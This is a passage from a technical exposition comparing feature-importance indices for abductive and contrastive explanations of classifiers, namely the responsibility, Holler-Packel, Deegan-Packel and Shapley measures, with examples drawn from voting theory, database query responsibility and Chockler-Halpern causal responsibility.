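The proof strengthens the objection because it uses nothing about the total except that it is fixed. Any aggregator that satisfies Minimal Monotonicity, Symmetry and Null Feature is therefore the only one that satisfies them with its own total. The responsibility index satisfies all three, so it is the only such aggregator whose scores add up to the sum of the responsibility scores, which is 11/6 for the loan. This is not a reason to adopt it, since nobody would independently want the loan scores to sum to 11/6. Uniqueness supports an index only if there is a reason for the total that does not depend on the index.

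Biradar and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem in 2021, when they proved the same theorems for contrastive explanations. They wrote that the Holler-Packel total is "not intuitively obvious" and serves mainly to limit the scores. They obtained the Deegan-Packel index by replacing that total with the number of explanations and keeping the other axioms.

The Deegan-Packel total is easier to defend, since "each explanation is worth one point" makes sense to someone who has never seen the index. The Holler-Packel total makes an explanation worth as many points as it has members, which restates the public-good assumption. The theorems are still useful because someone who accepts the three shared axioms can choose between the indices just by deciding how much an explanation is worth.

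The voting literature has a better argument for the Holler-Packel index. *Holler-Packel Value and Index* (Haradau and Napel, 2005) characterises it by a potential, a single number for the whole game. A player's score is the amount by which the potential falls when that player leaves. For simple games, the potential is the number of minimal winning coalitions. In the loan example, if we could no longer fix Credit, only {Age, Bank} would remain. The number of explanations would fall from three to one, so Credit's score is 2. The Deegan-Packel index also has a potential, the sum of 1/|S| over all explanations, but that number has no equally simple meaning.

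Two other properties in the 2021 paper describe the choice between these indices more directly than the totals do. Count Monotonicity requires that belonging to more explanations never lowers a feature's score and that features in equally many explanations score the same. Of the two indices, only Holler-Packel satisfies it, since Age and Credit belong to equally many explanations but have different Deegan-Packel scores. Individual Set Monotonicity requires that if an explanation shrinks to a proper subset, the features that remain in it score higher. Only Deegan-Packel satisfies this second property.

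### Why the scores cannot always sum to 1

Biradar and colleagues prove that no aggregator can satisfy Minimal Monotonicity, Symmetry and Null Feature and also produce scores that always add up to 1. Such a sum would be convenient because each score could then serve as a percentage of the credit.

Suppose a model has four features and the only explanation for a decision is {1, 2}. Features 3 and 4 score 0 by Null Feature. Features 1 and 2 have equal scores by Symmetry, so each scores 1/2.

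Now consider a decision whose explanations are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The explanations that contain feature 1 are the same as before, so by Minimal Monotonicity feature 1 still scores 1/2, and so does feature 2. The same argument, starting from a decision whose only explanation is {3, 4}, gives features 3 and 4 a score of 1/2 each. The four scores sum to 2, which contradicts the requirement that they sum to 1.

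The argument rules out a total of 1 and any other positive total that stays the same when explanations are added, including one that depends on the number of features. It does not apply to the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel totals, because they grow with the list of explanations.

Weighted FFA always sums to 1, so it must violate one of the other axioms. In this example, features 1 and 2 fall from 1/2 to 1/4 when {3, 4} is added to the list, which violates Minimal Monotonicity. FFA also violates it, since the same features fall from 1 to 1/2. The uniqueness theorems therefore apply to the raw indices, not to the normalised versions that Yu and colleagues proposed. This matters little when ranking the features of a single decision, but a feature's weighted FFA can differ between two applicants even if exactly the same explanations contain it in both decisions.

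### Deegan-Packel as a Shapley value

The Deegan-Packel index has a second derivation, from the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. A game assigns a number v(S) to each set S of players, with v(∅) = 0. Let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and pay each player the amount by which their arrival raises v. The Shapley value is a player's average payment over all possible orders:

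*Sh(i) = the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].*

The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, prove that the Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties. Two players who contribute equally to every set containing neither of them receive equal amounts. A player who never changes v receives 0. When two games are added together, each player receives the sum of their amounts in the two games. The players' amounts sum to v of the full set.

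To obtain the Deegan-Packel index, let v(S) be the number of abductive explanations contained in S. When feature i arrives, v rises by one for each explanation T that i completes by arriving after all the other members of T. Each member of T is equally likely to arrive last, so i completes each T that contains it with probability 1/|T|. The average increase in v when i arrives is therefore the sum of 1/|T| over all explanations T that contain i, which is φ(i).

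Suppose the loan features arrive in the order Bank, Age, Purpose, Credit. Bank completes nothing. Age completes {Age, Bank} and receives 1. Purpose completes nothing, and Credit receives 2 because it completes both {Age, Credit} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}. The amounts sum to 3, as they do in every order. The total in the axioms, which looked like a stipulation, is the total of this counting game.

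The Holler-Packel index comes from the same game. A feature added after all the others completes every explanation that contains it, so its credit is |M(i)|, which is its Holler-Packel index. The Deegan-Packel index is the feature's average credit over all orders. Only one feature can be last in any order, but the Holler-Packel index credits every feature as if it were last. Its total is therefore larger, because each explanation counts once for each of its members.

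Biradar and colleagues exclude the Shapley value from their framework because its formula needs sets other than the explanations. They mean the Shapley value of the game in which v is 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others. But the explanations determine which sets are sufficient, so one can calculate this value from the list of explanations. It still doesn't meet their definition of an aggregator, because its values always sum to 1 and so cannot satisfy Minimal Monotonicity.

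The derivation supports the Deegan-Packel index only to the extent that the number of explanations is a sensible value for a set of features. Bienvenu and colleagues defend the corresponding choice for databases by arguing that a conclusion is more robust when more irreducible sets of facts support it. This is plausible if the sets have little in common. In the doubling tree, however, all of the million or more explanations contain the feature in the final test, so freeing that one feature removes every guarantee. The count measures how many ways there are to guarantee the output, which can be very different from how hard it is to remove the guarantee.

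### Weighted sums from database research

Database researchers arrived at the same formula from a different problem. A database is a collection of facts, and a query is a question about them. When the answer is yes, researchers may want to know how much each fact contributed to it. A minimal support is a set of facts that is enough to make the answer yes, but is no longer enough if any fact is removed. It plays the same role as an abductive explanation, as long as adding facts never turns a yes into a no.

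Researchers in this field had usually applied the Shapley value to the game in which a set of facts is worth 1 if it makes the answer yes and 0 otherwise. Bienvenu and colleagues argue that the Shapley axioms do not justify this. The axiom about adding two games has no sensible meaning for yes-or-no questions, because two games each worth 1 add up to 2, which is neither yes nor no. They also see no reason why the scores should have the same total for every query and database. A fixed total means that a new relevant fact changes the scores of all the others.

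As an alternative, they proposed weighted sums of minimal supports. In terms of features, the score is:

*the sum of w(|S|) over all explanations S that contain i,*

where w is a function that sets the weight of an explanation according to its size. The function may also depend on n, the total number of features or facts. Setting w(k) = 1 gives the Holler-Packel index, and w(k) = 1/k gives the Deegan-Packel index. Anthony Hunter and Sébastien Konieczny had proved essentially the same link between the 1/k weights and the Shapley value in 2010, for measuring contradictions in knowledge bases.

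Bienvenu and colleagues want a good score to be symmetric and to be positive for exactly the relevant facts. Other things being equal, a fact should also score higher if it appears in smaller minimal supports, or if it appears in more of them. Any positive, strictly decreasing weight function satisfies both of these last conditions, so the Deegan-Packel index does too. The Holler-Packel index fails the size condition. With the explanations {1} and {2, 3}, all three features score 1, although feature 1 alone guarantees the output. The responsibility index fails the count condition. With {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}, all five features score 1/2, although feature 3 is in two explanations.

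"Other things being equal" proved difficult to define because minimal supports can overlap, both with each other and with supports that contain neither of the facts in question. These overlaps affect the Shapley value of the 0-or-1 game but not weighted sums. Bienvenu and colleagues see no conceptual reason to prefer either behaviour, but consider weighted sums simpler to understand and calculate.

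They also prove that every weighted sum is the Shapley value of some game. To see why this holds for features, let an explanation of size k be worth k × w(k), and let v(S) be the total worth of the explanations inside S. The Shapley value divides each explanation's worth equally among its k members, so each receives w(k) from it. The Holler-Packel index is therefore also a Shapley value, for a game in which an explanation is worth its size. Since every weight function gives a Shapley value, this property is no reason to prefer one over another. The choice still depends on what an explanation is worth, as it did with the required totals.

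One can also express the weights as probabilities, as Packel and Deegan's 1980 family allows. Suppose the members of a coalition split the prize equally and each coalition's probability is proportional to its size. In the loan example, the two pairs then have probability 2/7 each and the set of three has 3/7. The expected share of the prize is 2/7 each for Age, Credit and Bank, and 1/7 for Purpose. These shares are the Holler-Packel scores divided by their total. The Holler-Packel index thus ranks features the same way as an equal split that gives larger explanations more weight, so anyone who prefers short explanations has a reason to avoid it.

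*Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) has an example that shows how the weights affect the ranking. The query asks whether a recipe for sole is based on fish, and the answer follows from facts about the recipe and general rules about food. If we label the relevant facts a to g, the minimal supports are {a, b}, {c, d, e} and {c, f, g}. Fact a is in one small support, and fact c is in two larger ones.

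| Weight of a support with k facts | a and b | c | d, e, f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Holler-Packel) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/k (Deegan-Packel) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/k² | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

Fact c ranks first under the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel weights, but below a and b under the weight 1/k². The order changes when one support of size two outweighs two of size three, that is, when w(2) > 2w(3). The Shapley value of the 0-or-1 game also ranks a above c, with scores of about 0.243 and 0.210.

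Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2026), in *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation*, extend the scores to queries that also require some facts to be absent, such as a request for recipes with fish but no meat. Adding a fact can change the answer to such a query from yes to no, so the original definition of a minimal support no longer works well. One of their solutions allows the absence of a fact to be part of a support and receive a score. The other scores only facts that are present, but still requires the absences to hold in the full database. The same weighted sums apply to the minimal supports under either definition.

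### Weights that reproduce the responsibility ranking

The Deegan-Packel index favours small explanations only mildly. Biradar and colleagues (2021) compare a feature that forms an explanation by itself with a feature that belongs to three explanations of two features each. The first scores 1 and the second scores 3/2, even though the first determines the output by itself. They regard this as a flaw and conclude that the index is heavily biased towards the number of explanations.

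A steeper weight function removes the bias. Bienvenu and colleagues propose w(k) = 2⁻ᵏⁿ, where n is the number of features. Each additional member divides an explanation's weight by 2ⁿ, so no number of larger explanations can outweigh a smaller one.

To see why, suppose the smallest explanation containing feature a has k features, and every explanation containing feature b has at least k + 1. Feature a scores at least 2⁻ᵏⁿ. Only 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of features contain b, so b belongs to at most that many explanations, each with a weight of at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ⁿ. Its score is therefore at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ · 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ⁿ, which is half of 2⁻ᵏⁿ. So a ranks above b, as it does under the responsibility index.

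The same weights also break ties. If two features have smallest explanations of the same size, the one that belongs to more explanations of that size ranks higher. If those counts are equal too, the counts at the next larger size decide, and so on. Two features tie only if they belong to equally many explanations of every size.

In the loan example, n = 4, so a pair has weight 1/256 and a set of three has weight 1/4096. In units of 1/4096, a feature scores 16 for each pair that contains it and 1 for each set of three that contains it.

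| Feature | Responsibility | Pairs | Sets of three | Score in units of 1/4096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Credit | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Bank | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Purpose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Age, Credit and Bank tie under the responsibility index, but Age now ranks first because it belongs to two pairs. The score also determines the counts. For example, a feature with a score of 17 must belong to one pair and one set of three.

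The steep weights reproduce the responsibility ranking, but no weighted sum can reproduce the responsibility scores. Suppose a decision has the explanations {1, 2} and {1, 3}. All three features have a responsibility index of 1/2. A weighted sum gives w(2) to feature 2 and 2w(2) to feature 1, and these two values cannot both equal 1/2.

Bienvenu and colleagues also give a weight function, w(k) = 1 + 2⁻ᵏⁿ, that ranks features first by the number of explanations they appear in. The 2⁻ᵏⁿ terms always add up to less than 1, so the whole-number part of a feature's score is its Holler-Packel index. The fractional part breaks ties in favour of smaller explanations. In the loan example, Age scores about 2.008, Credit and Bank score about 2.004, and Purpose scores just over 1.

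These numbers are impractical for large inputs. For an image of 784 pixels, even a two-pixel explanation has a weight of 2⁻¹⁵⁶⁸, which is too small to represent in standard double precision. It is simpler to record how many explanations of each size contain a feature and compare the counts directly, starting with the smallest size for the responsibility ranking or with the overall total for the Holler-Packel ranking.

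## How the three indices treat features that share explanations

If every explanation that contains feature i also contains feature j, all three indices rank j at least as high as i. This is because j belongs to at least as many explanations, receives at least as much shared credit, and has a smallest explanation no larger than i's. Létoffé and colleagues list this property as minimal monotonicity, but Biradar and colleagues use that name for a property that compares one feature across two decisions.

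Two indices can therefore rank a pair of features in opposite orders only if each feature appears in an explanation that does not contain the other. The explanations must also differ in size. If they all have m features, the Deegan-Packel index is the Holler-Packel index divided by m, and every relevant feature has a responsibility index of 1/m.

### Copying a feature

Suppose a classifier with true-or-false features outputs 1 when "(A and B) or C" holds. For an instance in which all three are true, the explanations are {A, B} and {C}. If we add a feature B' that can substitute for B, the rule becomes "(A and (B or B')) or C". When B' is also true, the explanations are {A, B}, {A, B'} and {C}.

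| Feature | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, still 1/2 | 1, then 2 | 1/2, then 1 |
| B | 1/2, still 1/2 | 1, still 1 | 1/2, still 1/2 |
| B' | new, 1/2 | new, 1 | new, 1/2 |
| C | 1, still 1 | 1, still 1 | 1, still 1 |

The copy of B raises A's Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel scores but does not change B's. With k interchangeable versions of B, A has a Holler-Packel index of k and a Deegan-Packel index of k/2. C stays at 1 on both, so A overtakes C when there are two versions of B under Holler-Packel and three under Deegan-Packel. The responsibility scores are the same for every k, because copying B creates more explanations but no smaller ones.

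A's gain relative to B is justified. Before the copying, freeing either A or B was enough to break the guarantee that {A, B} gave. Now B' can replace B, but nothing can replace A. A's gain relative to C is harder to defend, since C still guarantees the output alone and A still does not. Under the Banzhaf value, which also counts larger sufficient sets, A's value rises from 1/4 to 3/8 with the first copy and stays below 1/2 however many follow. C's value falls from 3/4 to 5/8 with the first copy but stays above 1/2.

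Létoffé and colleagues criticise the Holler-Packel index with an example with the same structure. The explanations are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}, so features 6 and 7 are interchangeable. The Holler-Packel index gives features 2 to 5 a score of 2 and feature 1 a score of only 1, although feature 1 guarantees the output by itself. The Deegan-Packel index gives feature 1 a score of 1 and features 2 to 5 a score of 2/5. Létoffé and colleagues found it harder to construct a simple case in which the Deegan-Packel ranking is clearly wrong, but by the same standard, three versions of B are enough to produce one.

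A copy of a feature affects the scores only if the model can use it in place of the original. If a dataset records a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit but the model uses only the Celsius column, the Fahrenheit column is irrelevant and doesn't change the other features' scores.

Replacing every feature with the same number of interchangeable versions can change the Deegan-Packel ranking, because it favours features that need many partners. Suppose the explanations are {A, B} and {C}, so that A has an index of 1/2 and C has an index of 1. With three versions of each feature, {A, B} becomes nine pairs and {C} becomes three single features. Each version of A now belongs to three pairs and has an index of 3/2, while each version of C still has an index of 1. In general, k versions of every feature turn an explanation with m features into kᵐ explanations, so larger explanations multiply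 faster.

### Splitting a feature into parts

Suppose C means that the applicant lives in a certain postal district, and the software now stores the district code as two characters, C₁ and C₂. The rule becomes "(A and B) or (C₁ and C₂)", and the explanations are {A, B} and {C₁, C₂}.

| Index | C before the split | C₁ and C₂, each | C₁ and C₂, added | A and B, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
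| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The responsibility and Deegan-Packel scores fall from 1 to 1/2. If the code had three characters, each would score 1/3 and rank below A and B, even though the district matters to the model as much as before. The Holler-Packel scores don't fall, so their total grows with the number of parts. An analyst who added up the Holler-Packel scores of the columns from one source would see the district's importance double because the software stored it in two pieces.

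Splitting B into two features would lower A's score from 1/2 to 1/3 under the responsibility and Deegan-Packel indices. A's Holler-Packel score would stay at 1. Merging two features can likewise raise the score of a feature that shares an explanation with them.

Responsibility is therefore stable under copying but can change under splitting. For individual features outside the copied group, Holler-Packel can change under copying but is stable under splitting, and Deegan-Packel can change under both.

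Finely divided inputs such as pixels often combine the two. A model may recognise a shape from any sufficiently large part of it, so no single pixel is necessary or sufficient. In "(A and B) or C", we can represent this by replacing B with several parts and letting the model accept any t of them. Each explanation that contains A then consists of A and one choice of t parts. C scores 1 on all three indices, whatever the number of parts and the value of t.

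| What replaces B | A's responsibility | A's Holler-Packel | A's Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (B itself) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Four parts, any one enough | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Four parts, any two enough | 1/3 | 6 | 2 |
| Four parts, all needed | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Twenty parts, any ten enough | 1/11 | 184,756 | 16,796 |

In the last row, A's responsibility has fallen to less than a quarter of its original value, while its Deegan-Packel index has grown by a factor of more than 30,000. Dividing each explanation's credit by its size does little to offset such fast growth in the number of combinations. As a result, none of the indices gives comparable scores for the same picture at two resolutions. It makes sense to decide what counts as one feature before listing the explanations, for example by treating all the columns for a postal district as one feature.

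### A heavier feature with a lower score

Which feature should rank first is debatable in the copying and splitting examples, but a linear classifier gives a clearer standard. Suppose a classifier has five binary features with weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, and outputs 1 when the weights of the features equal to 1 add up to at least 51. In the instance being explained, all five features equal 1.

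A set of features is sufficient exactly when its own weights add up to at least 51, because the features left free might all switch off. Numbering the features in the order of their weights, the explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. The sets {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are not sufficient because each adds up to only 50.

| Feature | Weight | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
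|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1/2 | 4 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 20 | 1/2 | 2 | 3/4 |
| 3, 4 and 5, each | 15 | 1/3 | 3 | 11/12 |

Both counting indices rank feature 2, which has weight 20, below the features with weight 15. Yet feature 2 can replace any of these lighter features in any sufficient set, and the set will still be sufficient. Features 1 and 2 are also enough to guarantee the output, whereas feature 1 and a single lighter feature are not.

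Feature 2 loses credit because of this extra strength. Replacing feature 3 with feature 2 in {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 5} gives {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. Both sets are sufficient, but features 4 and 5 are now unnecessary, so both reduce to {1, 2}. Two explanations containing feature 3 therefore correspond to only one containing feature 2.

The same thing can happen in linear classifiers whose features are not binary. Each feature then counts for the largest amount by which changing it alone could move the total towards the threshold, rather than for its weight. A set of features is sufficient when the features outside it cannot together move the total across the threshold. Every decision of a linear classifier is therefore a weighted vote, with these amounts as the weights.

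### Why responsibility never reverses the order

Feature i dominates feature j if replacing j with i never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Heavier features always dominate lighter ones, but the definition does not use weights and applies to any classifier.

Suppose i dominates j, and let S be a smallest explanation containing j, with k members. If S also contains i, then i's smallest explanation has at most k members. If S doesn't contain i, replacing j with i gives a set that is sufficient by dominance. Removing i from this set leaves S without j, which is insufficient because S is irreducible, so i is critical in the new set. Discarding unnecessary features one at a time therefore never removes i, and it produces an explanation that contains i and has at most k members. In both cases, the responsibility index of i is at least as high as that of j.

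Discarding features can only raise feature i's responsibility score, because smaller explanations score higher. It can also merge several explanations into one, which can lower a score based on counting them.

Responsibility may still tie features that differ in strength, as it does with the features of weight 35 and 20. The steep weights w(k) = 2⁻ᵏⁿ break such ties by comparing counts size by size, without introducing reversals. Features 1 and 2 each belong to one pair, but feature 1 also belongs to three sets of three and feature 2 to none, so feature 1 ranks higher. Features 3, 4 and 5 belong to no pair, so they rank below both. This order matches the order of the features' own weights.

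To prove this in general, suppose i dominates j and the two features have equal counts at every size up to m. At these sizes, replacing j with i matches the explanations that contain j but not i one to one with those that contain i but not j. Now let S be an explanation of size m + 1 that contains j but not i, and let S′ be the set formed by replacing j with i. If S′ had an unnecessary feature, it would contain a smaller explanation that includes i. By the matching, replacing i with j in that smaller explanation would give an explanation strictly inside S, which is impossible because S is irreducible. So S′ is also an explanation of size m + 1, and i cannot have fewer explanations than j at the first size where their counts differ.

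When all explanations have the same size, the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices never rank a feature above one that dominates it. Freixas and Kurz (2014) prove this in *The cost of getting local monotonicity* for voting games in which dominance ranks all the players. If a dominating feature replaces a weaker one in an explanation, no feature can then be discarded, because that would leave an explanation smaller than the common size. But explanations of different sizes do not always cause a reversal. With weights 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 3, the heaviest feature belongs to three pairs, and each of the others belongs to one pair and one set of three. The heaviest feature therefore still scores highest on both indices.

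Another way to prevent reversals is to count only the smallest explanations of the whole decision. Dan Felsenthal proposed a power index of this kind in 2016, based on the winning coalitions with the fewest players. Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025) study it in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*. In the five-feature classifier, the only smallest explanation is {1, 2}, so features 3, 4 and 5 would receive no credit even though they are relevant. The responsibility index avoids this by using the smallest explanation that contains each feature.

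### The dispute over reversals in voting theory

The five weights come from a well-known voting example. Voting theorists call an index locally monotonic if a voter with more votes never has less power than a voter with fewer. The normalised Holler-Packel index, which they usually call the Public Good Index, is not locally monotonic, and they have argued for decades about whether this disqualifies it.

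In the 1990s, Felsenthal and Moshé Machover argued that a voter with more votes can contribute at least as much to passing a resolution as a voter with fewer. They called any measure of voting power that violates this "pathological". Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, recalls that when he applied the index to the Finnish parliament in 1978, its reversals made him question its validity, though he later came to defend them.

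Part of his defence is that votes are a poor guide to power, so it is odd to test a power index against them. Kurz (2018), in *Which criteria qualify power indices for applications?*, illustrates this with three members who hold 47%, 36% and 17% of the votes. Any two form a majority, so all three are equally powerful. But this doesn't answer the objection when it is stated in terms of dominance, because dominance depends only on which coalitions win. By that standard, the voter with 20 votes is stronger than a voter with 15.

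Holler and Napel (2004), in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures*, treat each minimal winning coalition as a different public good, such as a policy its members would enact. They attribute larger winning coalitions, which include someone whose vote contributed nothing, to luck or shared preferences rather than power. The voter with 20 votes is then essential to two possible goods, and each voter with 15 votes is essential to three. On this view, the reversal reflects a real difference in what the voters can help bring about.

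Holler adds a reason why strength can be a disadvantage. Suppose four voters have 45, 20, 20 and 15 votes and need 51 to win, and the two with 20 are looking for a partner. If the voter with 15 joins them, all three are essential, but if the voter with 45 joins instead, neither of the two with 20 is essential. Voters who care about being essential may therefore prefer the weaker partner.

In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover rejects the public-good story as incoherent. If everyone can enjoy a good without leaving less for others, nobody has a reason to exclude a voter who contributed nothing, so there is no reason to count only minimal coalitions. That restriction makes sense when the winners divide a fixed prize, as in the story behind the Deegan-Packel index. Machover distinguishes power as influence over the outcome from power as an expected share of a prize, and he considers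 reversals unacceptable in a measure of either. He allows that a compelling story could force us to give up the intuition against reversals, but says the story's supporters would then have to explain where the intuition goes wrong.

Little of the public-good defence applies to classifiers. All the explanations of a decision guarantee the same output, so they don't stand for different goods, and features don't choose their partners. Machover's objection is somewhat weaker too, because leaving out unnecessary features requires no account of bargaining. Feature 3 still appears in three of the five explanations and feature 2 in two, but that difference in frequency is no reason to call feature 3 more influential.

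Holler also suggests that a committee should treat a reversal as a warning to examine its rules. He and Napel had linked reversals to games that allow deadlocks, or that allow two opposing coalitions both to win. The game with 51 votes needed allows a deadlock, because the voters with 35 and 15 votes can face the other three with 50 votes on each side. In a classifier, neither situation is a fault. For example, the rule "(A and B) or C" has two explanations with no feature in common, and each guarantees the output.

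Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees introduced an example in which five people live by a lake. The lake becomes polluted if person 1 pollutes it or if at least three of the other four do. All five pollute it. The minimal sets sufficient to cause the pollution are {1} and the four groups of three that the others can form. Person 1 belongs to one of these sets and each of the others to three, so the Holler-Packel index ranks person 1 last. Braham and van Hees found this allocation questionable, since person 1 can pollute the lake alone, while the others can do so only in threes.

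Holler responds by asking who could have kept the lake clean. That takes person 1 and any two of the others, so there are six minimal sets. Person 1 belongs to all six and each of the others to three, so person 1 now ranks first. The groups that guarantee pollution are the abductive explanations, and the groups that could have prevented it are the contrastive ones. Counting memberships can therefore rank the same features in opposite orders, depending on the list. The Banzhaf value is the same for both questions. On the abductive list, responsibility gives person 1 a score of 1 and each of the others 1/3, while the Deegan-Packel index gives all five a score of 1.

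The dispute is unresolved. Kurz agrees with Holler that reversals should not rule the index out and that they may indicate special kinds of game, but says he has seen no convincing account of what they indicate. Preventing reversals also requires a large change to the index. Freixas and Kurz looked for mixtures of the Holler-Packel and Banzhaf counts that never reverse the order. In the five-feature example, giving the Banzhaf count one third of the weight is enough to bring feature 2 level with feature 3. To prevent reversals in general, they found that the mixture has to be closer to Banzhaf than to Holler-Packel.

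### Comparing models of the same loan

Developers may want to use the scores to see how changing a model affects a decision. Biradar and colleagues illustrate this with the second loan model, which rejects the same applicant for only two of the original three reasons, {Age, Credit} and {Age, Bank}. They say an index should ideally give a feature less importance when it belongs to fewer explanations.

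The table adds a third model, which keeps only rules 1 and 2 of the original. Age alone then guarantees the rejection, because a 22-year-old meets neither rule's age limit. The other explanation is {Purpose, Credit}. Each cell gives the responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel scores in that order.

| Feature | Original model | Second model | Rules 1 and 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1/2, 2, 1 | 1/2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
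| Credit | 1/2, 2, 5/6 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |
| Bank | 1/2, 2, 5/6 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Purpose | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |

Bank loses one explanation in the second model, so its Holler-Packel index halves and its Deegan-Packel index falls by 40%, while its responsibility stays at 1/2. A developer who looked only at responsibility would miss a real change in the applicant's options. Under the original model, the applicant could win approval by changing Bank together with either Age or Credit, but under the second model only the combination with Credit is still a minimal change.

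The third model shows the opposite risk. Age's responsibility doubles, its Holler-Packel index halves and its Deegan-Packel index stays the same. The Holler-Packel index falls because a single explanation, {Age}, has replaced the two pairs that contained Age, even though Age alone is now enough to guarantee the prediction.

Biradar and colleagues scored contrastive explanations for this reduced model in their 2021 paper. Age's count fell from three to two, while its Shapley-Shubik score rose from 0.417 to 0.666. They took this as a sign that indices satisfying Minimal Monotonicity are better suited to comparing models. The abductive explanations support the opposite conclusion, because Age can now guarantee the rejection alone, which matches the rise in its Shapley-Shubik score.

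Age's three scores change differently because the indices measure different things. Responsibility depends on the size of the smallest abductive explanation that includes Age, Holler-Packel counts the explanations that include it, and Deegan-Packel adds up its share of the credit for each of those explanations.

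## What "responsibility" means in causal theory and what it means here

The responsibility index takes its name from the "degree of responsibility", which Chockler and Halpern (2004) introduced in *Responsibility and Blame* to measure how much each of several causes contributed to an outcome. The two formulas look almost the same, but the causal measure is based on changes that would alter an outcome, while the index is based on feature values that guarantee one. A feature can therefore score high on one and low on the other.

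### Degrees of causal responsibility

By the simplest test of causation, something causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. This test fails when an outcome has more support than it needs. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so by this test nobody caused the victory.

Halpern and Judea Pearl had already proposed a more permissive test. A factor counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after changes to some other factors, provided that those changes leave the outcome in place as long as the factor itself keeps its actual value. Chockler and Halpern turned this into a matter of degree by counting the changes:

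*degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other factors that must change before the outcome depends on this one.*

A factor that is not a cause has degree 0.

In the 11–0 election, a voter could reverse the result only if five of the others first switched sides, making it 6–5. Four switches would leave it at 7–4, which one more voter cannot reverse. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters can already reverse it, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. The five losing voters have degree 0. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

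Chockler and Halpern did not intend this as a measure of moral responsibility, which also depends on a person's intentions and alternatives. They defined blame separately, as the expected degree of responsibility of an action, given what the person knew beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Features have no beliefs, so only responsibility carries over to classifiers.

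Another of their applications, closer to machine learning, is to engineered systems, where a component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. If no component's degree exceeds 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two.

### Contrastive explanations as causes

Biradar and colleagues (2021) applied the causal measure to classifiers, with the features as possible causes and the output as the effect. They assumed that no feature causally influences another, which avoids a well-known difficulty in which the degree of responsibility depends on which intermediate events the causal model includes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, each throw has degree 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy's throw has degree 0 and Suzy's has degree 1, or 1/2 if the modeller rules out the possibility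 that Billy's accurate throw misses. When features feed directly into the output, there are no intermediate events to include, so this difficulty does not arise.

Causes in Halpern and Pearl's sense are always single factors, so using them would not show how features work together. Biradar and colleagues therefore used but-for causes, which are the same sets as the contrastive explanations. If the smallest contrastive explanation containing a feature has m members, the feature's contrastive responsibility is 1/m.

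Changing the other m − 1 features as the contrastive explanation requires leaves the output the same, because the explanation is minimal, but makes the output depend on the remaining feature. So k is at most m − 1, and the causal degree is at least 1/m. The causal degree equals 1/m in the elections, where reversing an 11–0 result takes six voters and reversing a 6–5 result takes one.

A feature's causal degree can be higher than its contrastive responsibility, although Biradar and colleagues present the two measures as identical. Suppose a bank approves anyone with more than 100,000 in the bank, and any employed person with more than 50,000. It rejects an unemployed applicant who has 20,000. A large enough balance would win approval by itself, so {Bank} is the only contrastive explanation and employment has a contrastive responsibility of 0. But if the balance were 75,000, the rejection would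 depend on employment, so employment has a causal degree of 1/2. The results differ because the causal measure allows a change to the balance that does not reverse the decision by itself, while a contrastive explanation lets the balance take any value.

### The same formula over abductive explanations

In 2023, Biradar and colleagues kept the name and the formula but replaced contrastive explanations with abductive ones. They listed contrastive explanations among possible extensions of their framework.

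The elections show how much this changes the meaning. With 11 voters, any six votes for the winner guarantee victory and five do not, so every abductive explanation has six members, whatever the winning margin.

| Result | Contrastive responsibility of each winning voter | Abductive responsibility of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 10–1 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| 9–2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 8–3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
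| 7–4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |

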